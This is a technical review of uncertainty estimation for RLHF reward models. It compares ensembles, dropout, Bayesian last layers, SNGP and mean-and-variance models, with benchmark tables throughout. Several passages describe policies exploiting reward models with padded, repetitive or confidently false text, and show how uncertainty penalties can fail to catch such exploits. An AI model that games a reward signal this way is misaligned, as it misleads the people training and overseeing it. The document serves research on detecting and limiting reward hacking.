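Each method ranked the test replies by uncertainty, and the experimenters measured its errors on the half with the lowest uncertainty. The baseline was a reward model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a random half of the replies. The three measures were the mean squared error, the mean absolute error and $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The last column shows the paper's own method, which predicts quantiles of the rating and uses held-out data to set the width of its intervals so that they contain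 the true rating about 90% of the time.

| Dataset and measure | Random half | Dropout | Ensemble | Quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, squared error | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| HelpSteer, absolute error | 0.595 | 0.506 | 0.509 | 0.423 |
| HelpSteer, $R^2$ | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback, squared error | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| UltraFeedback, absolute error | 0.832 | 0.717 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
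| UltraFeedback, $R^2$ | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, squared error | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, absolute error | 0.206 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, $R^2$ | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

Dropout and the ensemble both beat the random half on every measure. The ensemble did much better than dropout on UltraFeedback, dropout had smaller errors on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the two were nearly equal on HelpSteer. The ensemble had a slightly better $R^2$ on all three datasets.

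The measures disagree because the methods selected different replies. Dividing the squared error by $1 - R^2$ gives the variance of the ratings in the selected half. On UltraFeedback, the variance was about 3.4 for the random half, 2.4 for dropout and 1.3 for the ensemble. The ensemble's squared error was 68% lower than the random half's, but its selected ratings also had 62% less variance. Much of its advantage therefore came from selecting replies with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. $R^2$ adjusts for this, and it improved only modestly with dropout and the ensemble.

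The results also mix how well a method predicts ratings with how well it ranks replies by uncertainty. An ensemble's average may predict ratings better than a single model on all replies, which would lower its error even if its uncertainty estimates ranked replies no better than chance. Errors on the full test set would separate the two, but the table gives errors only for the more certain half of replies.

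The quantile method scored best on every measure, but this is little evidence about posteriors because its intervals describe the spread of the ratings, which includes noise that more data would not remove. Such intervals can identify replies with predictable ratings but may not show where more comparisons would help. The paper lists a variational Bayesian last layer as a baseline but gives no results for it. Like *RewardUQ*, it tests reward models offline and leaves the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

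In both studies, neither dropout nor ensembles were consistently better than the other established methods, and the ranking depended on the dataset. An ensemble did well on UltraFeedback in both, compared with the Bayesian head in the February study and with dropout in the June study. Neither study collected repeated labels or measured joint predictions, so neither directly tested whether a method can distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among annotators.

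## Which methods notice inputs unlike their training data?

Inputs can be unfamiliar to a reward model because they come from a new domain, as when a model trained on chat scores computer code. They can also come from a policy that does better than any in the training data, like the Breakout agent that scored about 400 when no demonstration had scored above 32. Or an optimiser may have found them by searching for a high reward, which often leads to repetitive or padded text.

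An ideal posterior would have wide error bars in all of these cases, but the right response differs. A new domain calls for more labels or a better judge. An output that exploits the reward model calls for a penalty, but wide error bars alone don't distinguish exploits from improvements, so the same penalty would also hold back a policy that has improved.

### What a last layer can notice

In a Bayesian last layer, the standard deviation of a reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the embedding. The matrix $H$ starts at $\lambda I$, and comparisons can only add to it, so

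$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

The error bar reaches this limit when $z$ points in a direction that no comparison has tested.

The error bar cannot reflect anything the features leave out, so a false medical claim may look as familiar as a true one. An unfamiliar input may also activate few features, which makes $z$ short and the error bar narrow. If it activates none, the standard deviation is zero.

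Language models usually rescale the embedding to a roughly fixed length $L$ before the final layer, so a penalty of $k$ standard deviations cannot exceed $kL/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If 4,096 features each have a typical size of 1, $L$ is 64. With $\lambda = 100$ and $k = 1$, the largest penalty is then 6.4, and an exploit that raises the predicted reward by 10 would still gain at least 3.6 after the penalty.

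Optimisation also tends to avoid the directions with the widest error bars. Setting the gradient of the negative log posterior to zero gives

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\, d_i$$

so the MAP weights are a combination of the embedding differences $d_i$ in the training data. Moving $z$ in an untested direction leaves the predicted reward unchanged, so an optimiser has no reason to do it. It gains by going further in directions that the comparisons have tested.

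In the earlier example with eight comparisons, the first feature had a weight of 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.63. Raising that feature to 10 gives a reward of 10.6 ± 6.3. Subtracting one standard deviation ($k = 1$) leaves a penalised reward of 4.3. The penalised reward keeps rising as the feature grows unless $k$ is above 1.7. With 800 comparisons in the same proportions, the weight is 1.92 ± 0.11, and $k$ would have to exceed 18. If the feature is length, and people like longer replies only up to a point, the standard deviation barely reflects the error in the predicted reward for very long replies.

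### Far from the data

The best-known theoretical result about last layers and unfamiliar inputs comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) behaves like a linear function once its input is large enough. Multiplying the input by a growing number $\delta$ therefore pushes an ordinary classifier's confidence towards 100%, even if the input is noise. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights puts a limit on this:

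$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\, v_{\min}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean weight vector and $v_{\min}$ is the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction. Far from the data, the margin and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio levels off, and the averaged probability does too.

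The theorem covers a two-class classifier with fixed ReLU features and a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. It uses the standard approximation to the averaged sigmoid and describes the classifier's behavior as the input grows without limit. The Gaussian doesn't have to be an accurate posterior. A second theorem gives a similar limit for a Gaussian over all the weights.

The limit is below 1 but can be extremely close to it. In the example with eight comparisons, it is 0.94. With 800 comparisons, $v_{\min}$ is so small that the limit is within one part in a trillion of 1. Such high confidence is reasonable if more of the feature is always better, but the theorem doesn't prevent it when that assumption is false.

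The theorem doesn't cover language reward models, because text can't be scaled up like a numeric vector and the norm of its embedding stays roughly fixed. Atari trajectories come closer to the theorem's setting. A trajectory's total reward depends on its summed features, so idling for longer scales up those features, along with the mean and lower bound of the total reward, by the same factor. On Seaquest, Bayesian REX gave the idle policy a lower bound of about +0.008 per step, so idling for longer raised the bound on its total reward. On Beam Rider, the bound was −0.016 per step, so the total fell instead.

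Far from the training data, each ReLU network's predicted probability that the first item is preferred goes to 0 or 1. The average over an ensemble of these networks therefore approaches the fraction of members that favour the first item, which is 0.8 if four out of five do and 1 if all five do.

Kristiadi and colleagues also ran experiments with more than two classes, which the theorem does not cover. The table shows how often a network was less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers multiplied the noise images' pixel values by 2,000.

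| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (more classes) | House numbers | 78.8% | 80.4% | 80.1% |

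The last-layer Laplace approximation detected scaled noise perfectly for the CIFAR-10 network but was nearly useless for the MNIST network, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. The all-layer version, which used Kronecker-factored curvature, worked for both networks. On ordinary unfamiliar images, neither version changed ranking performance by more than two percentage points. Laplace lowered confidence on these images, but also on familiar ones.

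The choice of prior helped Kristiadi and colleagues detect unfamiliar inputs. They tuned its width to give high confidence on held-out images and low confidence on noise. They considered the usual criterion, the likelihood of held-out data, inadequate because it uses only points close to the training data. Studies of reward models normally tune the prior on held-out comparisons alone, so they don't tune the error bars for unfamiliar replies.

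### Idle policies in five Atari games

The appendix of *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* compares Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five reward networks and with dropout on the last layer. All three learned from the same 12 ranked demonstrations per game. The table gives the 5th-percentile lower bounds from the ensemble and dropout for three policies. Policy A is the weakest of four agents trained on the true score. The second policy was trained on the MAP reward from Bayesian REX and outscored A in every game. The third is the idle policy, which scored nothing.

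| Game | Ensemble: A | Ensemble: MAP-trained | Ensemble: idle | Dropout: A | Dropout: MAP-trained | Dropout: idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −119.5 | −2,743.4 | −5,643.7 | −1.5 | −148.7 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | −506.3 | −1,066.5 | −95,987.2 | 5.2 | 73.8 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | −137.7 | −1,854.1 | −3,875.9 | 398.0 | 799.5 | 849.8 |
| Seaquest | −320.9 | −1,820.1 | −28,209.7 | 49.5 | 319.8 | 10,478.5 |
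| Space Invaders | −136.8 | −387.2 | −311.9 | 0.8 | 52.5 | −8.6 |

The ensemble ranked idling below policy A in all five games. Bayesian REX did so in three, but ranked idling slightly above policy A on Breakout and well above it on Seaquest. Dropout ranked idling below policy A only on Beam Rider and Space Invaders. On Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, it gave idling a higher bound than even policy D, the strongest of the four agents.

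The ensemble penalized good play just as heavily. It ranked the MAP-trained policy below A in every game. On Space Invaders, it ranked that policy, which scored 928, below doing nothing. On Beam Rider, its bound was −304.0 for policy D, which scored about 2,660, compared with −119.5 for A, which scored about 450. Dropout ranked the MAP-trained policy below A only on Beam Rider. Bayesian REX ranked it below A on Breakout but not on Enduro or Space Invaders.

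The ensemble's mean reward was lower for idling than for policy A in every game, so its spread was not needed to reject idling. The mean reward ranked idling above policy D and the bound ranked it below A in only two of the 15 combinations of game and method. These were Bayesian REX and dropout on Beam Rider. In the other combinations, the verdict on idling mostly followed the mean reward.

### Why the Atari methods are hard to compare

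The ensemble trained on short snippets of play, which don't show how long each game lasted. Dropout training and the sampling step of Bayesian REX used whole games, so both could favour reward functions that mostly measure the number of steps. The ensemble's success may therefore come from its training data rather than from how it represents uncertainty.

In some games, the ensemble's rewards had the opposite fault. On Breakout, its average reward fell by about 0.4 for every step beyond the length of policy A's games, both for idling, which scored zero, and for a policy that scored 389. On Seaquest, the ensemble ranked policy A above the three stronger agents, and a new policy trained on the ensemble's reward scored zero. An ensemble that penalises survival will give idling a low bound because the game runs long, not because it detects unfamiliar inputs.

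Enduro is the best game for ruling out the effect of game length, because the idle policy and policy A both lasted about 3,322 steps. Bayesian REX and the ensemble ranked the idle policy below A, but dropout gave it a bound more than twice A's, so longer games don't explain dropout's failure there.

The lower bounds also included different sources of variation. Bayesian REX averaged the features over 100 games before computing a bound, so its spread came only from uncertainty about the reward. The ensemble and dropout bounds also included variation between games. For the ensemble, Brown and colleagues subtracted each member's average score for policy A from all of that member's scores, so A averages zero under every member. A's bound of −119.5 on Beam Rider therefore comes entirely from variation between games, while the bounds for other policies also include differences between members.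 This makes A look safer than it would with another baseline.

Some further differences favour one method or another. Only Bayesian REX had the self-supervised losses, and the ensemble's features could vary because it alone trained several complete networks. The idle policy on Breakout ran for 7,000 steps in the main Bayesian REX test and 99,994 in the other two. For the MAP-trained policy on Breakout, the printed ensemble bound of −1,066.5 is higher than the mean of −3,168.5, which may be a misprint. The experiment gives good reason to distrust last-layer dropout, but it doesn't settle whether an ensemble or a sampled posterior detects unfamiliar play better.

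### Where ensembles got their reputation

The belief that ensembles are the most reliable on unfamiliar data comes largely from image classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on data that differed increasingly from their training data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. On lightly distorted images, the methods had similar calibration errors. As the distortion increased, every method got worse, but an ensemble of ten networks had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals on heavily distorted images, so the ensemble's total size alone doesn't explain its advantage.

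Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but failed as images became more distorted. Dropout and variational inference did even worse when applied only to the last layer, falling below a plain network on distorted images and on images of house numbers.

The results for text were similar. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten other newsgroups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Ensembles gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. The last-layer methods made confident mistakes more often than the plain network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

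Ensembles did not do best in every test. On handwritten digits, variational inference over the whole network held up better than an ensemble. On advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categories had been scrambled.

These results may not carry over to reward models. The ensemble members were separate networks trained from random starting weights, while the members of a language reward ensemble usually start from the same pre-trained model and can share its errors. The last-layer methods tested were dropout and a variational Gaussian that ignored correlations between weights, so the results don't cover a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix.

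In July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still regarded full ensembles as the gold standard, but they rated some single-network methods just as highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. They need only one pass through the network, so good detection does not always require an ensemble's computation.

### Bayesian adapters under shift

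In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on language models with adapters, which are closer to modern reward models than the 2019 networks are. Their comparison included:

- Laplace-LoRA;
- an ensemble of ten adapters;
- dropout within the adapters;
- two variational methods, which learn a Gaussian over some of the adapter's parameters during training;
- a method that adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as it can without noticeably hurting its predictions.

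In the main test of unfamiliar inputs, an 8-billion-parameter model answered yes-or-no questions about medical scans with increasing amounts of added random noise. Every method became less accurate. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA, the variational methods and the noise-adding method were much less certain.

Temperature scaling was also competitive on this test, although it uses a single constant chosen on clean scans and so cannot adjust specifically for noise. The test measures uncertainty only on wrong answers, so a method that is less confident about everything can do well even if its uncertainty rises no more for noisy scans than for clean ones.

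Samplawski and colleagues also trained models to work out the output of logic circuits drawn as diagrams, then tested them on the same kind of circuit written as formulas, and did the reverse. Under every method, the models transferred well from diagrams to formulas but poorly in the other direction, and the choice of posterior made little difference.

The variational and noise-adding methods often beat the adapter ensemble and took less time to train. Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent across datasets and needed far more memory than the others at prediction time. These results suggest that ensembles aren't always best, at least when their members are adapters on one frozen model. In another test, on questions like those in the training data, the gap between Bayesian and ordinary adapters closed as the training set grew from 160 examples to about 10,000. Reward models often train on more comparisons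 than that. All of these tasks had fixed correct answers, and none involved preferences.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A system can ask a better judge about unfamiliar replies instead of penalising them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The preference model reads two replies together and predicts the difference between their rewards. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the system uses the judge's verdict instead.

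The uncertainty comes from a single network with a modified Bayesian last layer, a design called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process). The final hidden vector $h$ passes through a large set of fixed random cosine functions:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

where $D$ is the number of functions, $s^2$ sets their scale, and $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that never change. A Laplace approximation then gives a Gaussian over the weights on these features, with the same curvature formula as before.

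The cosine features make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. With a linear last layer, comparisons that determine the reward at $h$ also determine it at $10h$, because the two vectors point the same way. With the cosine features, the correlation between the rewards at two points is about $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$. This is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so a point far from all the training data keeps the uncertainty of the prior. That uncertainty has an upper limit because cosines are bounded.

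Distance in $h$ helps only if unfamiliar text produces values of $h$ far from those of the training data. SNGP therefore also limits how much some layers can stretch their inputs, which is meant to make distances between hidden vectors reflect real differences between texts.

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Its average uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on HelpSteer2. This held even among pairs with similar predicted reward differences, so close calls alone do not explain the increase. Accuracy on both benchmarks also fell as uncertainty rose. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number at random.

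| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

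On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs to the judge gave 38% of the improvement from sending every pair. On RM-Bench, sending 11% of pairs gave 18% of the improvement, and sending 44% gave 69%. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests they were harder.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a last-layer posterior can detect a new domain. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the comparison left out a simple rule that needs no posterior, which is to send the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted difference. Some of the gain may also come from identifying whole subjects rather than individual pairs. On RM-Bench the judge was far more accurate than the preference model at mathematics (95.7% against 59.5%) and code (87.8% against 54.2%), so sending it more pairs from those subjects would help even if the pairs within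 each subject were chosen at random.

The benefit in reinforcement learning was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a language model with the combined system, sending about 18% of comparisons to the judge. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the system sent random pairs to the judge and 28.1% with no judge. These differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

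### How few direct tests there are

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that an uncertainty penalty is only as informative as the posterior behind it, and names ensembles and Bayesian last layers as the two practical options. Very few studies have compared a Laplace reward model with an ensemble on unfamiliar preference data.

*RewardUQ* comes closest to testing this on new domains, because its training and test preferences came from different datasets, but it did not measure how much each method's error bars widened as the data became less like the training data. For optimised outputs, the main evidence is the 2024 best-of-n experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a penalty from Laplace-LoRA beat an ordinary ensemble. Zhou and Biyik included both methods in their control experiments, but they studied how to choose comparisons, not how error bars change when the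 data shifts.

More evidence exists for ensembles alone. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, using labels from a simulated annotator, and tested them on held-out prompts. Accuracy was 92.0% for the tenth of comparisons on which the models agreed most and 59.4% for the tenth on which they agreed least. Disagreement therefore helped predict errors, but the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of them. Disagreement was measured as the variance of the predicted probabilities, which tends to be larger for close calls, where mistakes are common anyway. The held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the test provides little evidence about new domains.

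The Atari results are nearly the only evidence on policies that have improved beyond the training data, and in those results the ensemble gave the most false alarms. No study appears to have trained a Laplace reward model and an ensemble on the same comparisons, then tested both on data increasingly unlike the training data. Ovadia and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers.

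## What uncertainty do these posteriors leave out?

Bayes' rule divides probability among the reward functions that a model can express, using an assumed pattern of label noise. If the model is misspecified, meaning that none of these reward functions combined with the assumed noise describes how the labels were produced, more labels make the posterior narrow around the candidate whose predictions come closest to the observed frequencies. The error bars shrink as usual because they measure only the uncertainty about which candidate fits best.

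### Two groups, one reward

In a simple example, 60% of annotators rank three replies to one prompt A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers consistently. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These rewards give the order B, A, C, which neither group holds.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the best single reward |
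|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

With a flat prior, B's margin over A is about 0.31 ± 0.56 after 10 labels per pair and 0.31 ± 0.06 after 1,000. At 1,000 labels, the posterior puts almost all its probability on B having the higher reward, although most annotators prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain where the compromise comes from. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each item's average chance of beating the others. Here B scores 0.7, A scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2.

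The compromise therefore depends on which pairs annotators see. If they compared only A and B, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. An acquisition function could change which reward the posterior converges to, as well as how quickly it converges. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the larger group falsely ranked C above B, the scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would come first.

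Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else, its average value is +1.2. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so a posterior over a single reward function narrows around a margin of −1.39 for including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

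### Mistakes that more labels reinforce

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. If they systematically favour long replies, length becomes part of the reward that explains their choices, and more labels concentrate the posterior around that reward. The comparisons alone don't show whether annotators are biased towards length or really prefer detail.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. A padded reply full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20, and a concise, useful one gets 8. The four replies in the group average 9, so the useful reply scores below average and training makes it less likely. The paper proposes giving less influence to rewards with wide intervals. That works if the reward model is uncertain about padding, but a bias shared by all annotators would leave the interval narrow.

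A feature missing from a frozen embedding has a similar effect. Suppose annotators always pick the factually correct reply, but the embedding records only how confident each reply sounds. If the correct reply is the more confident one in 80% of pairs, the estimated reward for confidence after 10,000 labels is 1.39 ± 0.03. A policy trained on this reward can learn to state falsehoods confidently, and the error bar does not reflect that risk.

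The assumed noise model can also be wrong. If half the labels are random and the model ignores this, it estimates a true margin of 3 as 0.98 and a true margin of 1 as 0.47. The first estimate is only about twice the second, so rescaling the rewards cannot correct both.

Labels from the same person aren't independent either. Suppose 100 annotators each label 100 pairs of a short and a long reply, and each always chooses the same way. If 60 of them prefer short replies, the usual posterior treats the 10,000 labels as independent and gives a reward margin of 0.41 ± 0.02 in favor of short replies. A different hundred annotators would typically shift the margin by about 0.2, so the error bar is ten times too narrow.

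### A mean and a variance for each reply

One response is to let the reward model predict a distribution for each reply instead of a number. The network has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward is a draw from $\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2)$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a model that gives each reply a distribution of scores. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an older relative, Thurstone's model of 1927, in which the noise is Gaussian and every item can have its own variance:

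$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one of their models with this formula. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* keeps the sigmoid and averages it over the Gaussian noise:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2\big)$$

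(The $\sigma$ around $m$ is the sigmoid, and the others are standard deviations.) The noise moves the preference probability toward 0.5. For a margin of 2, the probability is 0.88 without noise, 0.82 if each reward has a standard deviation of 1, 0.73 if it is 2, and 0.63 if it is 4.

This extra freedom lets Thurstone's model fit the example with three replies. The model can give A a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10, and give B and C means of 0 and −0.05 with standard deviations of 0.01. It then predicts 60%, 60% and nearly 100%, as observed. The wide distribution for A correctly shows that people disagree about A.

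### When can comparisons reveal the variance?

If every reply has the same variance, a noisy model with larger margins predicts almost the same labels as a noiseless model with smaller ones. Directly comparing two equally good replies doesn't reveal their variances either, because each reply is preferred with probability 0.5 whatever the variances are.

The evidence has to come from comparisons with other replies. Suppose A and B tie, but A beats a poor reply C 95% of the time while B beats it only 75% of the time. This can't be explained by giving each reply a single reward, but it can be if B's reward varies more from person to person, with some people liking B much less than others do.

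Estimating a separate variance for each reply takes many labels per prompt. In Thurstone's model, $n$ replies have $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations. Two of these can be fixed arbitrarily because the rewards have no set origin or scale, which leaves $2n-2$ unknowns to estimate from $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities. This requires at least four replies to a prompt, with enough labels on each of the six pairs to estimate its probability. Many preference datasets have two replies and one label per prompt, so the network can learn variances only by pooling similar replies across prompts.

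Overfitting can erase the learned variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* explains that training lowers the variance on pairs that the means rank correctly and raises it on pairs they rank wrongly, because the sigmoid is concave above zero and convex below it. If a network were large enough to rank every training pair correctly, training would push all of its variance toward zero.

### Disagreement is not ignorance

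The predicted variance is aleatoric, since it describes how the reward differs between annotators or occasions. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it isn't meant to cover uncertainty from limited data and may remain even with infinite data. *RewardUQ* also classifies models that predict this variance as aleatoric and leaves them out of its comparison.

An acquisition function that treats this variance as epistemic would keep requesting labels for replies that people disagree about, although more labels would not reduce the variance. The predicted variance is also a single trained network's estimate, and on unfamiliar text it can be too small for the same reasons that the mean can be wrong.

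A penalty on the variance also discourages replies that matter greatly to a minority. In the chatbot example, a Gaussian with the correct mean (1.2) and standard deviation (4.4) has a 1st percentile of −9.0. A cautious system would withhold the grant information to avoid a loss of 9, although nobody loses more than 1.

A posterior over the network that predicts the mean and variance, or an ensemble of such networks, can represent both kinds of uncertainty. The total variance is then the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, which is the epistemic part.

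### What the mean-and-variance models achieved

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models received no label showing which standard applied. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and each came with a safe reply and a harmful one. They tried a Gaussian version of the method and a categorical one, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values.

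| Model | Score used for ranking | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking replies by mean reward worked less well than using an ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from penalising disagreement. Penalising aleatoric variance was appropriate here because the harmful replies were the ones on which the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. An ordinary model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher just 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at predicting which reply was more helpful.

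The method can also measure hidden context across a whole dataset by calculating how much of the variation in rewards the predicted means explain. For the Gaussian version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower share on the combined labels suggests more hidden context there, but the values clearly depend on the form of the distribution.

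Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, avoided having to infer variances from comparisons by training on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They started from two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models and tried several ways of training the new output layer. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

| Training | First base model | Second base model |
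|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single predicted rating | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Squared error on a sampled rating | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The best-scoring model was trained by sampling a rating from its predicted distribution and minimising the squared error. The expected loss is $(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $R$ is the true rating, so it is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero. This training can make the means more robust, but it does not make the variance a reliable measure of uncertainty. Lou and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty with the maximum-likelihood version, which scored slightly below a model with no variance.

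To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three of these models and measured the largest gap between their rewards. The gap was larger on arithmetic, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, but the variance predicted by a single model was also larger there. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy beat the initial policy 60.2% of the time without a penalty and did significantly better when they penalised replies with high uncertainty.

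The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* learns from ordinary comparisons. It scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the mean of five such models. A policy trained with it by reinforcement learning reached a peak win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's replies, as judged by a smaller model. The peak was 50.3% with the best ensemble and 49.1% with the ordinary reward model.

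These gains don't show that the predicted variance is useful by itself, because the method penalises a different quantity. It measures how much a reply's reward distribution overlaps with those of other replies:

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances. A penalty on $\sigma$ alone did worse. The overlap also depends on the means, so if two rewards have standard deviations of 1, moving their means from 4 apart to 2 apart raises the overlap from 0.14 to 0.61 without any change in variance. When the experimenters reversed some of the training labels, the measured uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. But conflicting labels also pull the means together, which by itself would produce the same pattern. If an exploit raises one reply's mean to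 8 above the others, again with standard deviations of 1, its overlap with them is only 0.0003, so the most suspicious reply gets almost no penalty.

### Annotators with different noise levels

Disagreement can also come from some annotators being more careful than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one reward for everyone but multiply the margin by a factor that depends on the annotator's profile $x$:

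$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

An annotator is reliable when $s(x)$ is large, chooses at random when it is zero, and tends to choose the worse reply when it is negative.

The model therefore treats different tastes as differences in rationality. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $s(x)$ changes no prediction, so Liu and colleagues fix the influence of one part of the profile. If two groups hold opposite views, which group counts as irrational depends on this convention. The model also cannot fit the two groups in the three-reply example, because neither group's margins are a multiple of the other's.

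The method produces large-sample confidence intervals for the rewards, which serve the same purpose as a Bayesian posterior. The intervals are wider because they account for uncertainty about $s(x)$. In simulations where the model was correct, 95% intervals contained the true reward in 92–94% of trials with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people, using frozen features from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised an annotator's factor by 0.203 (interval 0.196 to 0.210), while fluency in English raised it by only 0.009. These intervals were calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but each person supplied about 28 of them, so the intervals may be several times too narrow.

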